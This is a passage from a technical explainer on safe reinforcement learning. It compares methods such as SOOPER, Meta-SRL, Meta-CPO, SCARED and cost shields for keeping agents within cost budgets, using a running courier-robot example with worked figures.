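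The learner trains mostly inside this model, where breaking the budget does no harm. A simulated episode ends whenever the baseline would take over, and the learner then receives a low estimate of the reward the baseline would earn from there. It therefore learns to avoid handovers when it can safely earn more than the baseline. It also receives a bonus for visiting uncertain states, and the data it collects there make later forecasts less pessimistic. On two tasks that Wendl and colleagues examined, handovers became less frequent during training.

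Because SOOPER checks each action separately, it can be stricter than the budget requires. At the courier's junction, the forecast for turning towards the square is at least 4, so with a budget of 2 the baseline always takes over and the robot earns 6 per trip instead of 7.33. Wendl and colleagues prove that lost reward grows more slowly than the number of episodes, but their proof assumes continuous actions and smooth dynamics, so it doesn't cover a choice between two routes.

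### How well SOOPER works in tests

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid and a race car. They trained each baseline in a simulator with different physics from the test, then let SOOPER continue learning under the test physics. They ran each experiment five times and estimated costs by averaging over 128 episodes. SOOPER's average cost stayed within budget throughout training on all five tasks. No other method that stayed within budget achieved clearly higher reward. SOOPER also stayed within budget when random noise shifted its actions by up to 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1.

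The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Starting from a baseline trained in a simulator, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward while keeping the measured cost within the limit throughout learning, over five repetitions. It also improved on a baseline trained from 25,000 recorded steps on the real car, roughly ten minutes of driving, again without exceeding the limit. These results are good evidence that the method can work outside a simulator, although they cover only one short task with a small car.

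The guarantee depends on a calibrated model, whose stated range of uncertainty includes the car's true behaviour everywhere. If the model is overconfident, the handover comes too late. In the example where the cost so far is 6, suppose the forecast adds 3 but following the plan would really add 5. SOOPER approves the action, and the expected total is 11, above the limit of 10. If forecasts are never more than e too low, the earlier reasoning shows that the expected total is at most 10 + e. But as with any learned cost forecast, small errors at each step can make e large over a long episode.

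Neural networks trained on the same data can also make similar predictions that are all wrong. This is most likely in unfamiliar states, which the learner enters when it explores and which the baseline may never have visited. A larger uncertainty penalty made SOOPER more reliable in one of the simulated tasks but reduced its reward somewhat. Wendl and colleagues report that the networks' uncertainty estimates were reliable in their tests, but testing a few tasks can't show that the condition holds everywhere.

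### Does a safe baseline mean the problem is already half solved?

A critic can object that these methods assume the hardest part is already done, which is finding a policy that is safe in the real environment and proving that it is safe. For a new kind of robot or a poorly understood chemical process, finding that policy may itself require dangerous experiments. Chow and colleagues, for example, suggest using the policy with the lowest expected cost as the baseline, but an agent that doesn't know its environment would have to learn that policy first.

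In many applications, however, a cautious policy already exists. Li, Shu and colleagues give the example of a rule-based driving controller that prioritizes avoiding collisions and keeps to strict speed limits. Engineers can also train a baseline in a simulator, from recorded data or from human demonstrations. Such a policy can be far from a full solution. On the race car, SOOPER doubled the reward of the policy it started from. Agents may also be able to learn a safe starting policy from many related tasks.

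The reply is convincing for cars and factory equipment, where people have operated similar machines for years. It is weaker when the simulator may be wrong in ways nobody has anticipated, because the baseline must be safe under every plausible version of the real environment. The baseline must also leave some budget unused. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* assumes a set of starting policies that meet the budget with a margin, and proves that these policies remain available in every later episode.

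A fallback policy that is safe but does little else also slows learning. In one simulated navigation task, Wendl and colleagues halved the size of the goal and compared two fallbacks for an agent that had already trained on the larger goal. One was a hand-written rule that braked the robot, and the other was the policy trained on the larger goal. Both kept the cost within budget, but the agent learned faster with the trained policy. An agent that started from scratch failed to master the task within 200 episodes with either fallback.

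### Zero violation still allows costly episodes

For agents with a budget, every guarantee in this section limits only expected cost, so a single episode can still exceed the budget. SOOPER's running check accounts for the cost so far, but its forecast is also an average over chance events. In the example, an approved action with a sum of 9 can still lead to an episode that costs 15 if the rest of the trip goes badly. The proof also uses discounted cost, which gives later steps less weight, so it protects less against violations late in a long episode, although the experiments counted every step equally.

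When a good episode can't make up for a harm, an agent would need a safe baseline that meets one of the stricter limits described earlier, and it would need to predict the chance of failure instead of the average cost. Wendl and colleagues do not cover limits on the probability of reaching particular states, or learning from a single run that never resets. They leave both to future work.

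## Can training on earlier tasks reduce violations on a new one?

An agent that must never break its constraint needs a safe baseline policy, which for a new task could come from experience with similar tasks. In meta-learning, an agent trains on many tasks so that it can learn a new one with less experience. An agent that needs fewer trials on the real task has fewer chances to break its constraint there. The training tasks often run in a simulator, where violations harm nobody.

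However, the starting policy that adapts fastest is not always safe. Suppose the courier company has already worked in three towns. The rewards are 10 and 6 as before, the slow route always costs 1 and the budget is 2, but the fast route is more crowded in some towns. The last column shows the cost of a policy that takes the fast route 34% of the time, which is the average of the best policies for the three towns.

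| Town | Cost of fast route | Best share of fast trips | Cost of the average policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1/2 | 1.69 |
| B | 4 | 1/3 | 2.03 |
| C | 6 | 1/5 | 2.72 |

A robot that doesn't know which of these towns it is in could start with the average policy. That policy is never far from the best one, but in town C the robot would begin well over budget. If the robot instead starts by always going slow, it stays within budget in every town but begins further from the best policy. Early methods aimed for a starting policy like the average one, while later methods aimed for a cautious one like always going slow.

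### An outer learner around CRPO

*A CMDP-within-online Framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Ding and colleagues, 2024; first presented at a conference in 2023) proved the first guarantees for meta-learning with constraints. In the paper's method, Meta-SRL, tasks arrive one at a time, and an outer learner chooses how to start each one.

1. The outer learner supplies a starting policy and a step size α.
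2. CRPO, which raises reward while cost is within a tolerance of the budget and lowers cost otherwise, makes M updates on the task and returns a policy.
3. The outer learner estimates how often the returned policy visits each state.
4. It moves the starting policy towards the returned policy, mostly in the states that the returned policy visits often, and adjusts the step size for the next task.

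The reason this helps is visible in CRPO's bound for a single task. If reward and cost per step are at most 1, the returned policy exceeds the budget by at most

2K/(αM) + 4αSA/(1−γ)³,

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. K is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the starting policy from the task's best policy, averaged over the states that the best policy visits. The first term is large if the start is far away and the steps are few or small. The second is large if the steps are too big. With the best step size, the sum is proportional to √(K/M), so a closer start gives a smaller bound. The same bound applies to lost reward.

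Let D² be the average of K over all tasks for the best single starting policy. D is zero if one policy is best for every task, and it grows as the best policies move apart. In the ideal case, where the outer learner finds out the true best policy after each task, Khattar and colleagues prove that the average violation over T tasks is at most of order

(1/√M) · √(log T / T + D²).

For the three towns, the best single starting policy is the average policy, which gives a D² of 0.034. Starting with an even chance of each route would give an average K of 0.083, so learning the starting policy lowers the bound by about 36%.

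The next table gives the second factor of the bound, √(log T / T + D²), for three families of tasks.

| Number of tasks T | Identical tasks (D² = 0) | The three towns (D² = 0.034) | Very different tasks (D² = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

More tasks help until log T / T falls to about D², which for the towns takes about 150 tasks. After that, only more updates per task reduce the bound much, and halving it takes four times as many updates. The full bound also contains a factor of SA/(1−γ)³ under the square root, which is 10 million with 20 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.98. With D² = 0.034, the bound falls below 1 only after about 340,000 updates per task, even without the remaining constants.

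In practice, the outer learner has only the policy that CRPO returned and data from the many policies it tried. The bound then contains 1/√T instead of log T / T, and it also includes the average estimation error per task. D² now dominates after about 870 towns instead of 150. Khattar and colleagues also analyse tasks that drift over time, where the bound depends on how far the best starting policy moves from one task to the next.

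### What the task average leaves out

The definition behind these bounds is

average violation = (1/T) Σₜ (C(π̂ₜ) − d),

where π̂ₜ is the policy returned for task t and each task has its own cost and budget. This is a signed sum taken over tasks instead of episodes. If the courier's returned policies cost 3 in one town and 1 in the next, the average violation is zero.

The sum also counts only the policies that CRPO returns. CRPO picks each one at random from the policies whose estimated cost was within the tolerance. The proof allows half of the policies that CRPO tries on a task, and sometimes more, to exceed the tolerance. A new task could therefore begin with a long run of violations that are not included in the average.

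Another assumption limits how safe the starting policy can be. K is infinite if the starting policy gives zero probability to an action the best policy uses, so Khattar and colleagues require the starting policy to give every action some minimum probability in every state. It therefore can't rule out dangerous actions, and even a small chance of taking one at each step adds up over a long episode.

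### How Meta-SRL performed

Khattar and colleagues tested Meta-SRL on four simulated problems, with 10 to 250 training tasks and ten runs per method. In the simplest, Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid and incurs a cost if it falls into a hole. After training on ten grids with different layouts, the agent trained on a new one for 40 episodes. The comparison methods also used CRPO but started from a random policy, the policy for one earlier task, or a plain average of earlier policies.

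When the tasks differed widely, Meta-SRL reached high reward and low cost sooner than the other methods. On Acrobot, a swinging two-link arm, and on a two-legged running robot, a policy copied from one earlier task earned high reward but did not meet the constraints in the time allowed. But when the Frozen Lake grids differed by only one square, copying a policy worked about as well as Meta-SRL.

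A plain average of the policies from earlier tasks often did badly, and on the running robot it did badly even when the tasks were similar. Khattar and colleagues suggest that the policies for different tasks interfered with each other. Meta-SRL's average gives each policy more weight in the states it visits often and little weight in those it rarely visits.

The experiments support the claim that a good start speeds up learning under constraints. They show less about the effect of task similarity, because the paper gives the same range of walking directions for the humanoid robot's "similar" and "different" tasks. No comparison includes a method that starts from a known safe policy.

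A later paper, *All-time safety and sample-efficient meta update for online safe meta reinforcement learning* (2025), changes the outer learner by treating the choice of starting parameters for each task as a separate reinforcement learning problem. The state is the current task, and the action is the starting parameters for the next task.

### Learning through the updates

Meta-SRL moves the starting policy towards the policies that worked. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), a widely used method for unconstrained tasks, instead calculates how a small change to the starting policy would affect the result of training, and adjusts the starting policy to improve that result. *Constrained Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Safety Guarantee with Differentiable Convex Programming* (Cho and Sun, 2023) extended MAML to constraints with a method called Meta-CPO.

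In each round, Meta-CPO samples five tasks and trains a separate policy on each with five CPO updates, starting every policy from the same weights. It then measures the policies' average reward and average cost and computes how both depend on the starting weights. Finally, it applies one CPO update to the starting weights, which raises the average reward while keeping the average cost within the limit.

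That dependence is hard to compute because each CPO update is itself the solution of a small constrained problem. Cho and Sun use software that differentiates the conditions a solution must satisfy, which gives the rate at which the solution changes as the problem changes. Multiplying these rates over five updates shows how the final policy depends on the starting one.

Suppose each CPO update changes the courier robot's share of fast trips by at most 0.1. Starting from the average policy, the robot reaches the best policy in any of the three towns within two updates, but in town C it first follows policies that cost 2.72 and 2.22. Starting from "always slow", it needs up to five updates but stays within budget throughout.

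Cho and Sun argue that if every update stays within its trust region, the starting policy never gets worse from one round to the next. They don't bound how often the agent exceeds the limit while it adapts. The outer constraint is an average over tasks, so a safe task can again make up for an unsafe one. Their software could not handle the usual measure of distance between policies, so they used the plain distance between network weights, which they acknowledge can undermine the guarantee. The software also restricted them to small networks, with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units.

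### Starting within budget on every task

Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, replace the average constraint with one for each task. Among starting policies that are within budget on every task in the family, they look for the one that earns the most reward after adapting. In the courier's towns, the starting policy may go fast at most one time in five, because of town C.

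Each adaptation step reweights the actions with a formula like FOCOPS's, but the method solves for the Lagrange multiplier on the cost at every step instead of adjusting it gradually. It also counts any change in the policy as extra predicted cost, so that prediction errors can't push the true cost over the limit.

If the old policy is within budget, the new one is too, and it earns at least as much reward. The same reasoning applies to each later update, so every policy in the sequence is safe. Xu and Zhu call this anytime safety. It is a stronger property than a low average violation over tasks because it covers the first policy on a new task and every one after it.

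This safety weakens the reward guarantee, and how much depends on how different the tasks are. Let B be an amount that grows with the spread of the tasks and in proportion to 1/(1−γ)². When Xu and Zhu's method is strictly safe, the proof compares its reward only with that of the best policy for the smaller budget d − B. The proof can use the best policy for the full budget instead if the method is allowed to exceed that budget by up to B. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes B about 110 times larger if nothing else changes. If B exceeds the Slater constant, no policy meets the smaller budget, so the strict version has no meaningful reward guarantee.

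Xu and Zhu tested the method on six simulated robot tasks. They report the highest cost across all test tasks, a stricter measure than the average because one unsafe task is enough to raise it. Having a formula for each step also saves computation. *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning* reports up to 70% less training time and 50% less testing time than earlier methods.

### Trying out candidates cautiously

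Ni and Kamgarpour point out in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (January 2026) that Xu and Zhu's guarantee assumes the agent knows the new task. A real agent has to learn what the task is by acting in it. Ni and Kamgarpour's method keeps the agent safe while it learns.

In the training phase, the method samples many tasks in a simulator and picks a small covering set, so that nearly every task is close to at least one member. The distance between two tasks is the largest difference in any reward, cost, starting probability or transition distribution. The method builds the set by repeatedly adding the task that has the most uncovered tasks close to it. It then learns a near-optimal policy for each member, and one further policy that is safely within budget on all of them.

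On the real task, the agent begins with the shared safe policy and selects the candidate with the highest predicted reward. It runs a mixture policy that follows the candidate with a small probability and the safe policy otherwise. If the average reward or cost differs from the prediction by more than chance and training error could explain, the agent discards the candidate and moves to the next. Otherwise, it raises the probability of following the candidate.

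Suppose the courier is in town C but doesn't know it, and no trip can cost more than 10. A mixture that follows the candidate policy one time in nine then costs at most 2 on average, however bad the candidate is. The table shows the results when each town's best policy is the candidate.

| Candidate from | Predicted reward | Its cost in town C | Predicted cost of mixture | Actual cost of mixture |
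|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 8.00 | 3.50 | 1.11 | 1.28 |
| Town B | 7.33 | 2.67 | 1.11 | 1.19 |
| Town C | 6.80 | 2.00 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

The robot tries the policy from town A first because it has the highest expected reward. After enough trips, the average cost is clearly above 1.11, so the robot discards that policy, and later the one from town B. The robot's expected cost never exceeds 2, although either policy on its own would have been over budget.

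The probability of following the candidate has to rise gradually because the candidate's cost is hard to estimate when it is rarely followed. If it is followed one time in nine, an error of 0.01 in the mixture's average cost could mean an error of 0.09 in the candidate's. Each increase in the probability makes the next estimate more precise. When training errors are very small, each increase multiplies the odds of following the candidate by about 1.5, so going from one time in nine to 90% takes 11 increases.

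### How much experience this saves

Ni and Kamgarpour prove that with high probability every policy the agent runs is within budget, and that finding a near-optimal policy takes about

𝒞(D) / (ξ²ε²(1−γ)⁵)

samples from the new task, leaving out logarithms. Here 𝒞(D) is the number of tasks needed to cover nearly all of the task distribution D, ε is the allowed loss of reward, and ξ is a margin by which one policy stays within budget on every task.

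They also prove a matching lower bound. For some task distributions, no algorithm can succeed with fewer samples, even one that can sample any state and action it chooses. This bound holds even when only the final policy has to be feasible. So in the worst case, staying safe during learning increases the number of samples needed by at most logarithmic factors.

The best comparable method without a training phase needs about S²A/(ξ²ε²(1−γ)⁶) samples. With 20 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.98, training therefore saves experience if 𝒞(D) is below about 80,000. 𝒞(D) is more likely to be that small when most tasks are close to a typical one, but the covering set must be very fine. Each member must be within about ξε(1−γ)³ of the tasks it covers, or 0.00004 for ξ = 5 and ε = 1.

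Suppose the tasks differ in one parameter, spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and the distance between two tasks equals the difference in that parameter. About 6,250 tasks cover the range, and training reduces the samples needed about 13-fold. With two such parameters, covering the range takes about 39 million tasks, and the bound is worse than the one for learning from scratch. Ni and Kamgarpour acknowledge that training offers little benefit when tasks are spread evenly over many dimensions.

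The guarantee can also fail, with a probability of up to 26δ + 9δ log 𝒞(D) for a setting δ. With δ = 0.001 and 6,250 tasks in the set, that is about 10%. At these values, the procedure begins by sampling 48 million tasks, which is feasible only with a simulator that needs very little compute, although the proof's bounds are probably more conservative than practice requires.

The experiment used a 7 × 7 grid in which random noise sometimes sends the agent in the wrong direction. The best policy takes a shortcut between two unsafe areas when there is little noise, but goes the long way around the edge when there is more. On ten test tasks with different noise levels, Ni and Kamgarpour's method lost about half as much reward while learning as the best of three other methods, including Xu and Zhu's. All four methods started from the same safe policy and stayed within budget.

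This is a favourable test because the tasks differ only in noise level. A safe policy for all of them was also easy to find, since any policy feasible at the highest noise level is feasible at the lower ones.

### Is there one policy that is safe on every task?

Xu and Zhu's method and Ni and Kamgarpour's both depend on simultaneous feasibility, the assumption that a single policy can stay within budget on every task, with a margin to spare. Ni and Kamgarpour give the example of driving, where the assumption holds if one policy avoids all collisions in every task.

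The assumption is plausible when the agent has a harmless option that works on every task, such as a warehouse robot stopping or the courier taking the slow route. It fails when the safe action on one task is dangerous on another. This happened to the courier when it knew that one route had a cost of 4 and the other a cost of 1, but not which was which. No single policy was safe in both versions of the task, although each version had its own safe policy.

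Whether one policy can be safe on every task depends partly on what the agent can observe. A car that always keeps left is safe in Britain and dangerous in France, but a policy that reads the road signs can be safe in both. Differences the agent can observe therefore do little harm, while hidden ones, such as the grip of an icy road, may make a shared safe policy impossible or very cautious.

The size of the margin matters, as well as whether the policy exists. In the courier's three towns, always going slow leaves 1 unit of budget unused. If the company added a fourth town where the slow route used 1.9 units, the shared margin ξ would fall to 0.1. Because the sample bound contains 1/ξ², the bound would rise a hundredfold for every town, including the original three, where the slow route still leaves 1 unit unused.

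The assumption only partly solves the problem. The search for a shared safe policy takes place in the simulator, where mistakes do no harm, and it can start from knowledge of the whole family of tasks. But the critic's objection to safe baselines still applies, because the policy is safe on the real task only if the simulated tasks include one close enough to it.

### Tracking which task the agent faces

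An agent can also carry over a prediction of danger instead of a safe policy. *MESA* (2021) trains a safety critic on recorded data from environments with different dynamics, then adapts the critic with a small dataset from the new environment. The agent uses the adapted critic and a recovery policy to stay safe while it learns there.

*Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (Li, Tang and Azizan, September 2026) goes further by letting the prediction depend on the agent's belief about its task. It defines an information state as the physical state together with the probability the agent gives to each possible task. After every step, Bayes' rule shifts probability toward the tasks under which the observed outcome was more likely.

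The method measures safety as the probability of never entering an unsafe state. If g is 1 in a safe state and 0 in an unsafe one, the safety value of taking action a in information state s is

Q(s,a) = g(s) · E[V(s′)],

where s′ is the next information state and V(s′) is the safety value of the best action there. Because a violation multiplies the value by zero, later good behaviour can't make up for it, unlike with a limit on expected cost.

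Suppose one of two alleys contains an open manhole, and the robot thinks either alley is equally likely to have it. Entering either alley at once has a safety value of 0.5. If the robot can first look into one of them, the value of looking is 1, because it will then know which alley to take. Looking changes the robot's belief but not its position, so a critic that takes only position as input would assign no benefit to looking.

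An agent can be safe even when no fixed choice is safe on every task. In this example, a policy that looks first and acts on what it sees is safe in both versions, provided looking is harmless.

Exact beliefs are usually too hard to compute, so the practical algorithm, ISDAC, uses a network to summarise the agent's recent experience. The critics and policies take this summary as input. One policy is trained for reward and another only for safety. If the safety critic's risk estimate for a proposed action is too high, the agent takes the safety policy's action instead. On a new task, the weights stay fixed and only the summary changes.

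ISDAC learns a discounted form of the safety value, so it gives little weight to late violations unless the discount factor is close to 1.

Li, Tang and Azizan tested ISDAC on a simulated two-legged runner with a speed limit. In one test, the robot had to run forwards or backwards. In the other, it trained on 100 target speeds between 0 and 3, with a limit of 1.5, and was then tested on 30 new targets. ISDAC had almost no violations and earned competitive reward. A standard meta-learning method without constraints often broke the limit. Adding a Lagrange multiplier reduced the violations but did not bring them close to zero. The results come from three training runs.

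These tests don't examine the main reason for tracking beliefs. The speed limit was the same in every task, so the robot had to work out what would earn reward but not what was dangerous. Li, Tang and Azizan also didn't compare directly with the earlier methods (Meta-SRL, Meta-CPO and Xu and Zhu's method), because they could not get satisfactory performance from those methods with the same amount of experience.

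### When the new task is unlike the training tasks

All the guarantees in this section apply either to tasks the agent has already met or to new tasks from the same distribution. They may not apply to a new town that differs in ways no earlier town did.

For Meta-SRL, an unusual task can make the learned starting policy worse than an untrained one. With four actions, a starting policy that chooses evenly among them has a divergence K of at most log 4, or about 1.4. A learned starting policy may give an action that was never useful before the minimum probability, say 0.001. If the new task requires that action in every state, K is log 1,000, or about 6.9. CRPO's bound grows with the square root of K, so it is about 2.2 times as large with the learned policy as with the even one.

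The consequences are more serious for methods meant to be safe from the first trial. If the slow route costs 2.5 in the new town, the courier's shared safe policy exceeds the budget immediately. Xu and Zhu's argument then fails at its first step, because each policy is guaranteed to be safe only if the previous one was. Ni and Kamgarpour's agent might detect that its average cost matches no prediction and discard every candidate, but it would have no safe policy to return to. They leave such shifts to future work.

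A long horizon makes even small differences dangerous. In Ni and Kamgarpour's proof, a task at distance x from a training task can change a policy's expected total cost by up to

x · (1/(1−γ) + 2γ/(1−γ)²).

At γ = 0.98, the factor in brackets is 4,950. A shared policy with a margin of 5 is therefore certain to stay within budget only if the new task is within about 0.001 of a training task. This is a worst case, in which every small difference between the tasks raises the agent's cost.

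The experimental evidence is more encouraging. Cho and Sun tested Meta-CPO outside its training range. One robot trained on circles with a radius of 1 to 1.5 and was then tested on circles with a radius of 2 to 2.5. Another trained with 3 to 7 hazards and a cost limit of 10, then was tested with 7 to 12 hazards and a limit of 5. Meta-CPO adapted and met the limits, while the other methods were unstable or failed. However, the new tasks were harder versions of familiar ones, and each method had only three training runs. The results show that a starting point learned from earlier tasks can still be useful outside its training range, but not that the agent is safe there from the first episode.

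A designer can guard against surprises by training on a wider range of tasks, with more kinds of towns, weather and hardware faults. According to the theory, a wider range requires a larger covering set, usually leaves a smaller shared margin, and increases the amount B that Xu and Zhu's method must either subtract from the budget or risk in violations. The agent is then safe on more tasks but learns more slowly on each.

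## Can an agent keep to its budget while it works out a new or changing task?

Most of the meta-learning methods described so far update a network's weights on each new task. In-context adaptation keeps the weights frozen and instead gives the network, at each step, a record of states, actions, rewards and costs from the current episode and earlier episodes on the same task. If a robot hits an unseen obstacle in its second episode, the collision is still in the input in its tenth, and a well-trained network steers around the spot. A common explanation is that the network has learned to run something like a reinforcement learning algorithm internally each time it computes an action.

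Frozen weights make safety harder because no update can correct a flaw in the policy, so a network that reacts too slowly to costs will do so on every new task. But freezing also removes the risk that an update makes the policy worse, and engineers can supply the budget as another input. A network trained with many budgets can then take fewer risks with a budget of 2 than with a budget of 10. As in Sauté RL, the methods below subtract each cost from this input during the episode, so the input always equals the remaining budget.

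### SCARED: one price for every episode

In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026) require an agent to keep its expected cost within the budget d in every episode of a new task, including the first. Their training method, SCARED, repeatedly draws a random task and budget and lets the agent act for several episodes.

A separate Lagrange multiplier for each episode would fix the number of episodes in advance, and later multipliers could get too few updates. A single multiplier on total cost would penalise episodes that are already within budget. SCARED therefore uses one multiplier but applies it only to the excess:

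maximise Σₖ Rₖ − λ Σₖ max(0, Cₖ − d)

λ ← max(0, λ + η maxₖ (Cₖ − d)).

Here Rₖ and Cₖ are the expected reward and cost of episode k, and η is a step size. The penalty has the same form as P3O's, but λ keeps rising as long as any episode is over budget. Moeini and colleagues prove that if this procedure converges, the resulting policy is the best one that meets the constraint, but they do not prove that it converges.

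As implemented, SCARED is stricter than these formulas because it uses the actual costs of sampled episodes instead of expected costs. It penalises each episode that went over budget, and adjusts λ according to the most expensive episode in each history. Suppose the courier trains on histories of 50 trips. If it goes fast one time in three, nearly every history contains a trip that costs 4, so λ keeps rising. λ stops rising only when the most expensive trip in a history costs 2 on average, which happens at about one fast trip in 120. In practice, SCARED therefore comes closer to limiting the cost of every episode than to limiting the average cost.

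### How unfamiliar were the test tasks?

In the simplest test, the agent crossed a 9 × 9 grid with 25 obstacles. It saw only its own position and had to find the goal and the obstacles by running into them. Goals and obstacles were mostly near the centre, where the agent started, during training, but mostly near the edge in the tests. A square four steps from the centre had 0.14 times the centre's sampling weight in training and 7.4 times in the tests. Two tasks with simulated robots used the same design. Two running tasks had a speed limit, and their tests used target speeds that were new but within the training range.

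On all five tasks, SCARED's reward rose and its cost fell as the history grew. Moeini and colleagues also tested 100 budgets per task, from 1 to 10 on the grid, 10 to 50 for the navigating robots and 0 to 5 for the runners. Reward rose with the budget, and nearly all episodes stayed within it. Xu and Zhu's meta-learning method did not reduce its violations as it adapted, and its behaviour did not vary with the budget. These results don't contradict their safety proof, which requires a starting policy within budget on every task.

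These tests are harder than ones with new goals scattered among the old ones, but obstacles still had a cost of 1 and the goal still ended the episode. The agent therefore had to search in new places rather than work out a new kind of danger. The network's memory of 1,500 steps was exactly long enough for a whole test (50 episodes of 30 steps on the grid, or 20 of 75 steps for the navigating robots), so the tests don't show what happens when a robot works for so long that its early collisions drop out of memory. With a memory of 150 steps, SCARED struggled on the grid.

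### Checking each action against the remaining budget

SCARED's network takes the remaining budget as an input, but nothing forces it to stay within that budget. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, add an explicit check, called a shield. Four cost critics, which also take the history as input and stay frozen after training, predict the cost still to come after each candidate action. The shield uses the highest of the four predictions, Q. If Q exceeds the remaining budget B, the shield multiplies the action's probability by exp(B − Q) and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

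At the courier's junction, B is 2 and accurate critics predict a cost of 4 for the fast turn towards the square and 1 for the other turn. The shield multiplies the probability of the fast turn by exp(−2), or 0.14, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. If the frozen policy chose evenly, the robot would take the fast turn 12% of the time. But if the frozen policy chose the fast turn 99% of the time, the robot would still take it 93% of the time, at an average cost of 3.8. A soft check like this is much less effective when the frozen policy strongly favours a costly action. For robots with continuous actions, the shield also chooses among only eight actions sampled from the frozen policy, all of which may be bad.

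Kwon and colleagues compared SCARED with and without the shield across a range of budgets.

| Task | Change in total reward | Change in average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | +54% | −44% |
| Point robot | +36% | −2% |
| Car robot | +10% | −1% |
| Ant | +31% | −74% |
| HalfCheetah | −39% | −81% |

An agent can earn more reward at lower cost because avoiding obstacles can also get it to the goal sooner, and because SCARED left much of its budget unused on the grid. The point and car robots incurred more cost with the shield in their first episodes and less afterwards. The point robot's average cost was 25% lower from the third episode onwards, but only barely lower over the whole test. A shield that relies on the history has little data at the start, when an agent on a new task most needs protection.

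The shield was too cautious on HalfCheetah. Kwon and colleagues point out that their model of how the situation changes from step to step had its largest errors on that task. The shield doesn't use that model to pick actions, so the errors are at most indirect evidence of why it was too cautious.

Average cost exceeded the budget only when the budget was close to zero. The shield's proof does not guarantee this result. It bounds how far an episode can exceed the budget by a sum, over all steps, of the critics' errors, the model's errors and the extra predicted cost of not choosing the lowest-cost action. The bound therefore loosens as episodes get longer. The version in the experiments also multiplied the remaining budget by 1.25 or 1.5 before comparing it with the critics' cost predictions, which allowed some actions that were predicted to exceed the budget.

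### Learning from a teacher's histories

SCARED needs a simulator to practise in, whereas algorithm distillation trains on recorded histories. The network learns to predict the next action of an agent that is improving, and so learns to improve in the same way. An early safe version copied agents trained with PPO-Lag. It earned negative reward on both running tasks and rarely reached the goal with the car robot.

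Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, replaced those agents with a teacher designed to show how behaviour should depend on the budget. On the grid, the teacher explores more readily while it has plenty of budget, avoids any move that has already incurred a cost, and follows the shortest safe route it knows once it has found the goal. The network's inputs include a target reward and the remaining budget. On the grid, histories with varied starting budgets worked better than histories that all started with the largest one, raising reward by 0.17 and lowering average cost by about 0.8. Elsewhere, reward mostly rose, but cost rose in some cases and fell in others.

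Their second addition, A-Lag, partly makes up for the frozen weights by adjusting a multiplier during use. An extra output ĉ predicts each action's immediate cost, and A-Lag multiplies the action's probability by exp(−λĉ). A-Lag starts the multiplier λ at zero and adjusts it after each episode by the usual primal-dual rule. If the courier's frozen policy goes fast half the time, a λ of 0.23 lowers that to a third of the time.

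This works for the courier when a trip is a single decision. In the 500-step version, both turns at the junction have an immediate cost of zero, so no value of λ changes which one the courier takes. A-Lag can discourage a step with an immediate cost, but not an earlier step that makes that cost unavoidable.

The next table compares the same network with λ held at zero and with λ adjusting. Reward is the average over the last three episodes, and the other columns cover all episodes.

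| Task | Reward | Average cost | Episodes over budget | Average excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.88 → 0.83 | 3.6 → 3.5 | 20.9% → 18.0% | 0.54 → 0.39 |
| Point robot | 0.16 → 0.16 | 10.2 → 9.7 | 13.9% → 13.7% | 4.2 → 3.9 |
| Car robot | 0.51 → 0.46 | 14.3 → 11.8 | 20.1% → 16.4% | 5.7 → 4.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 221 → 219 | 3.9 → 3.6 | 18.2% → 15.8% | 2.2 → 2.0 |
| Ant | 289 → 286 | 3.5 → 4.1 | 21.0% → 18.4% | 1.6 → 2.2 |

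The multiplier helps a little but lowers reward somewhat. On Ant, violations became rarer, but episodes that went over budget did so by about 12 on average, up from about 7.

Average cost also hides many of the violations. Budgets on the grid ranged from 1 to 15 and averaged 8, while the agent's cost averaged only 3.5. Yet 18% of its episodes went over budget, mainly because a cost within a budget of 12 can exceed a budget of 2. The shield's results are average costs, so they could hide violations too. Kwon and colleagues did not compare A-Lag with SCARED or the shield, and their grid was larger, so the figures don't show which method is safest.

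### When the task changes during use

In all these tests, the task stayed the same while the agent adapted, so every entry in its history remained true. Run and Ding (2026) point out in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* that old entries can become misleading when the environment changes, and can become useful again if earlier conditions return.

Suppose the courier robot has made 50 trips in town A, half of them by the fast route, which has cost 3 each time. A festival then raises that cost to 6. If the robot keeps going fast half the time, its expected cost per trip rises from 2 to 3.5. If it estimates the fast route's cost by averaging over all its fast trips, it needs 125 more of them before the estimate reaches 5.5. An average over only the last five fast trips would reach 6 after five more, but it would be noisier, and the robot would have to relearn the higher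 cost at next year's festival.

An agent could instead tighten its limits before the change arrives. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, proposes a method of this kind, LILAC+, for a policy that may keep learning during use. LILAC+ estimates current conditions, forecasts them over the next H steps and computes

ρ = (forecast change / H) / (speed of change the agent can handle).

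The denominator is an estimate based on the largest recent change that the agent got through without its emergency fallback. If ρ is above 1, conditions may change faster than the agent can safely adapt. The limit on the cost of the next step is then

(B/N) / (1 + aR + b max(0, ρ − 1)),

where B is the remaining budget, N is the number of steps left, R is the predicted risk, and a and b are constants. With 10 units of budget left for 100 steps, the basic limit is 0.1 per step. If aR is 0.5, b is 1 and ρ is 2, the limit falls to 0.04. LILAC+ also adjusts rules such as the minimum gap between cars to the forecast, and replaces any action that breaks a limit.

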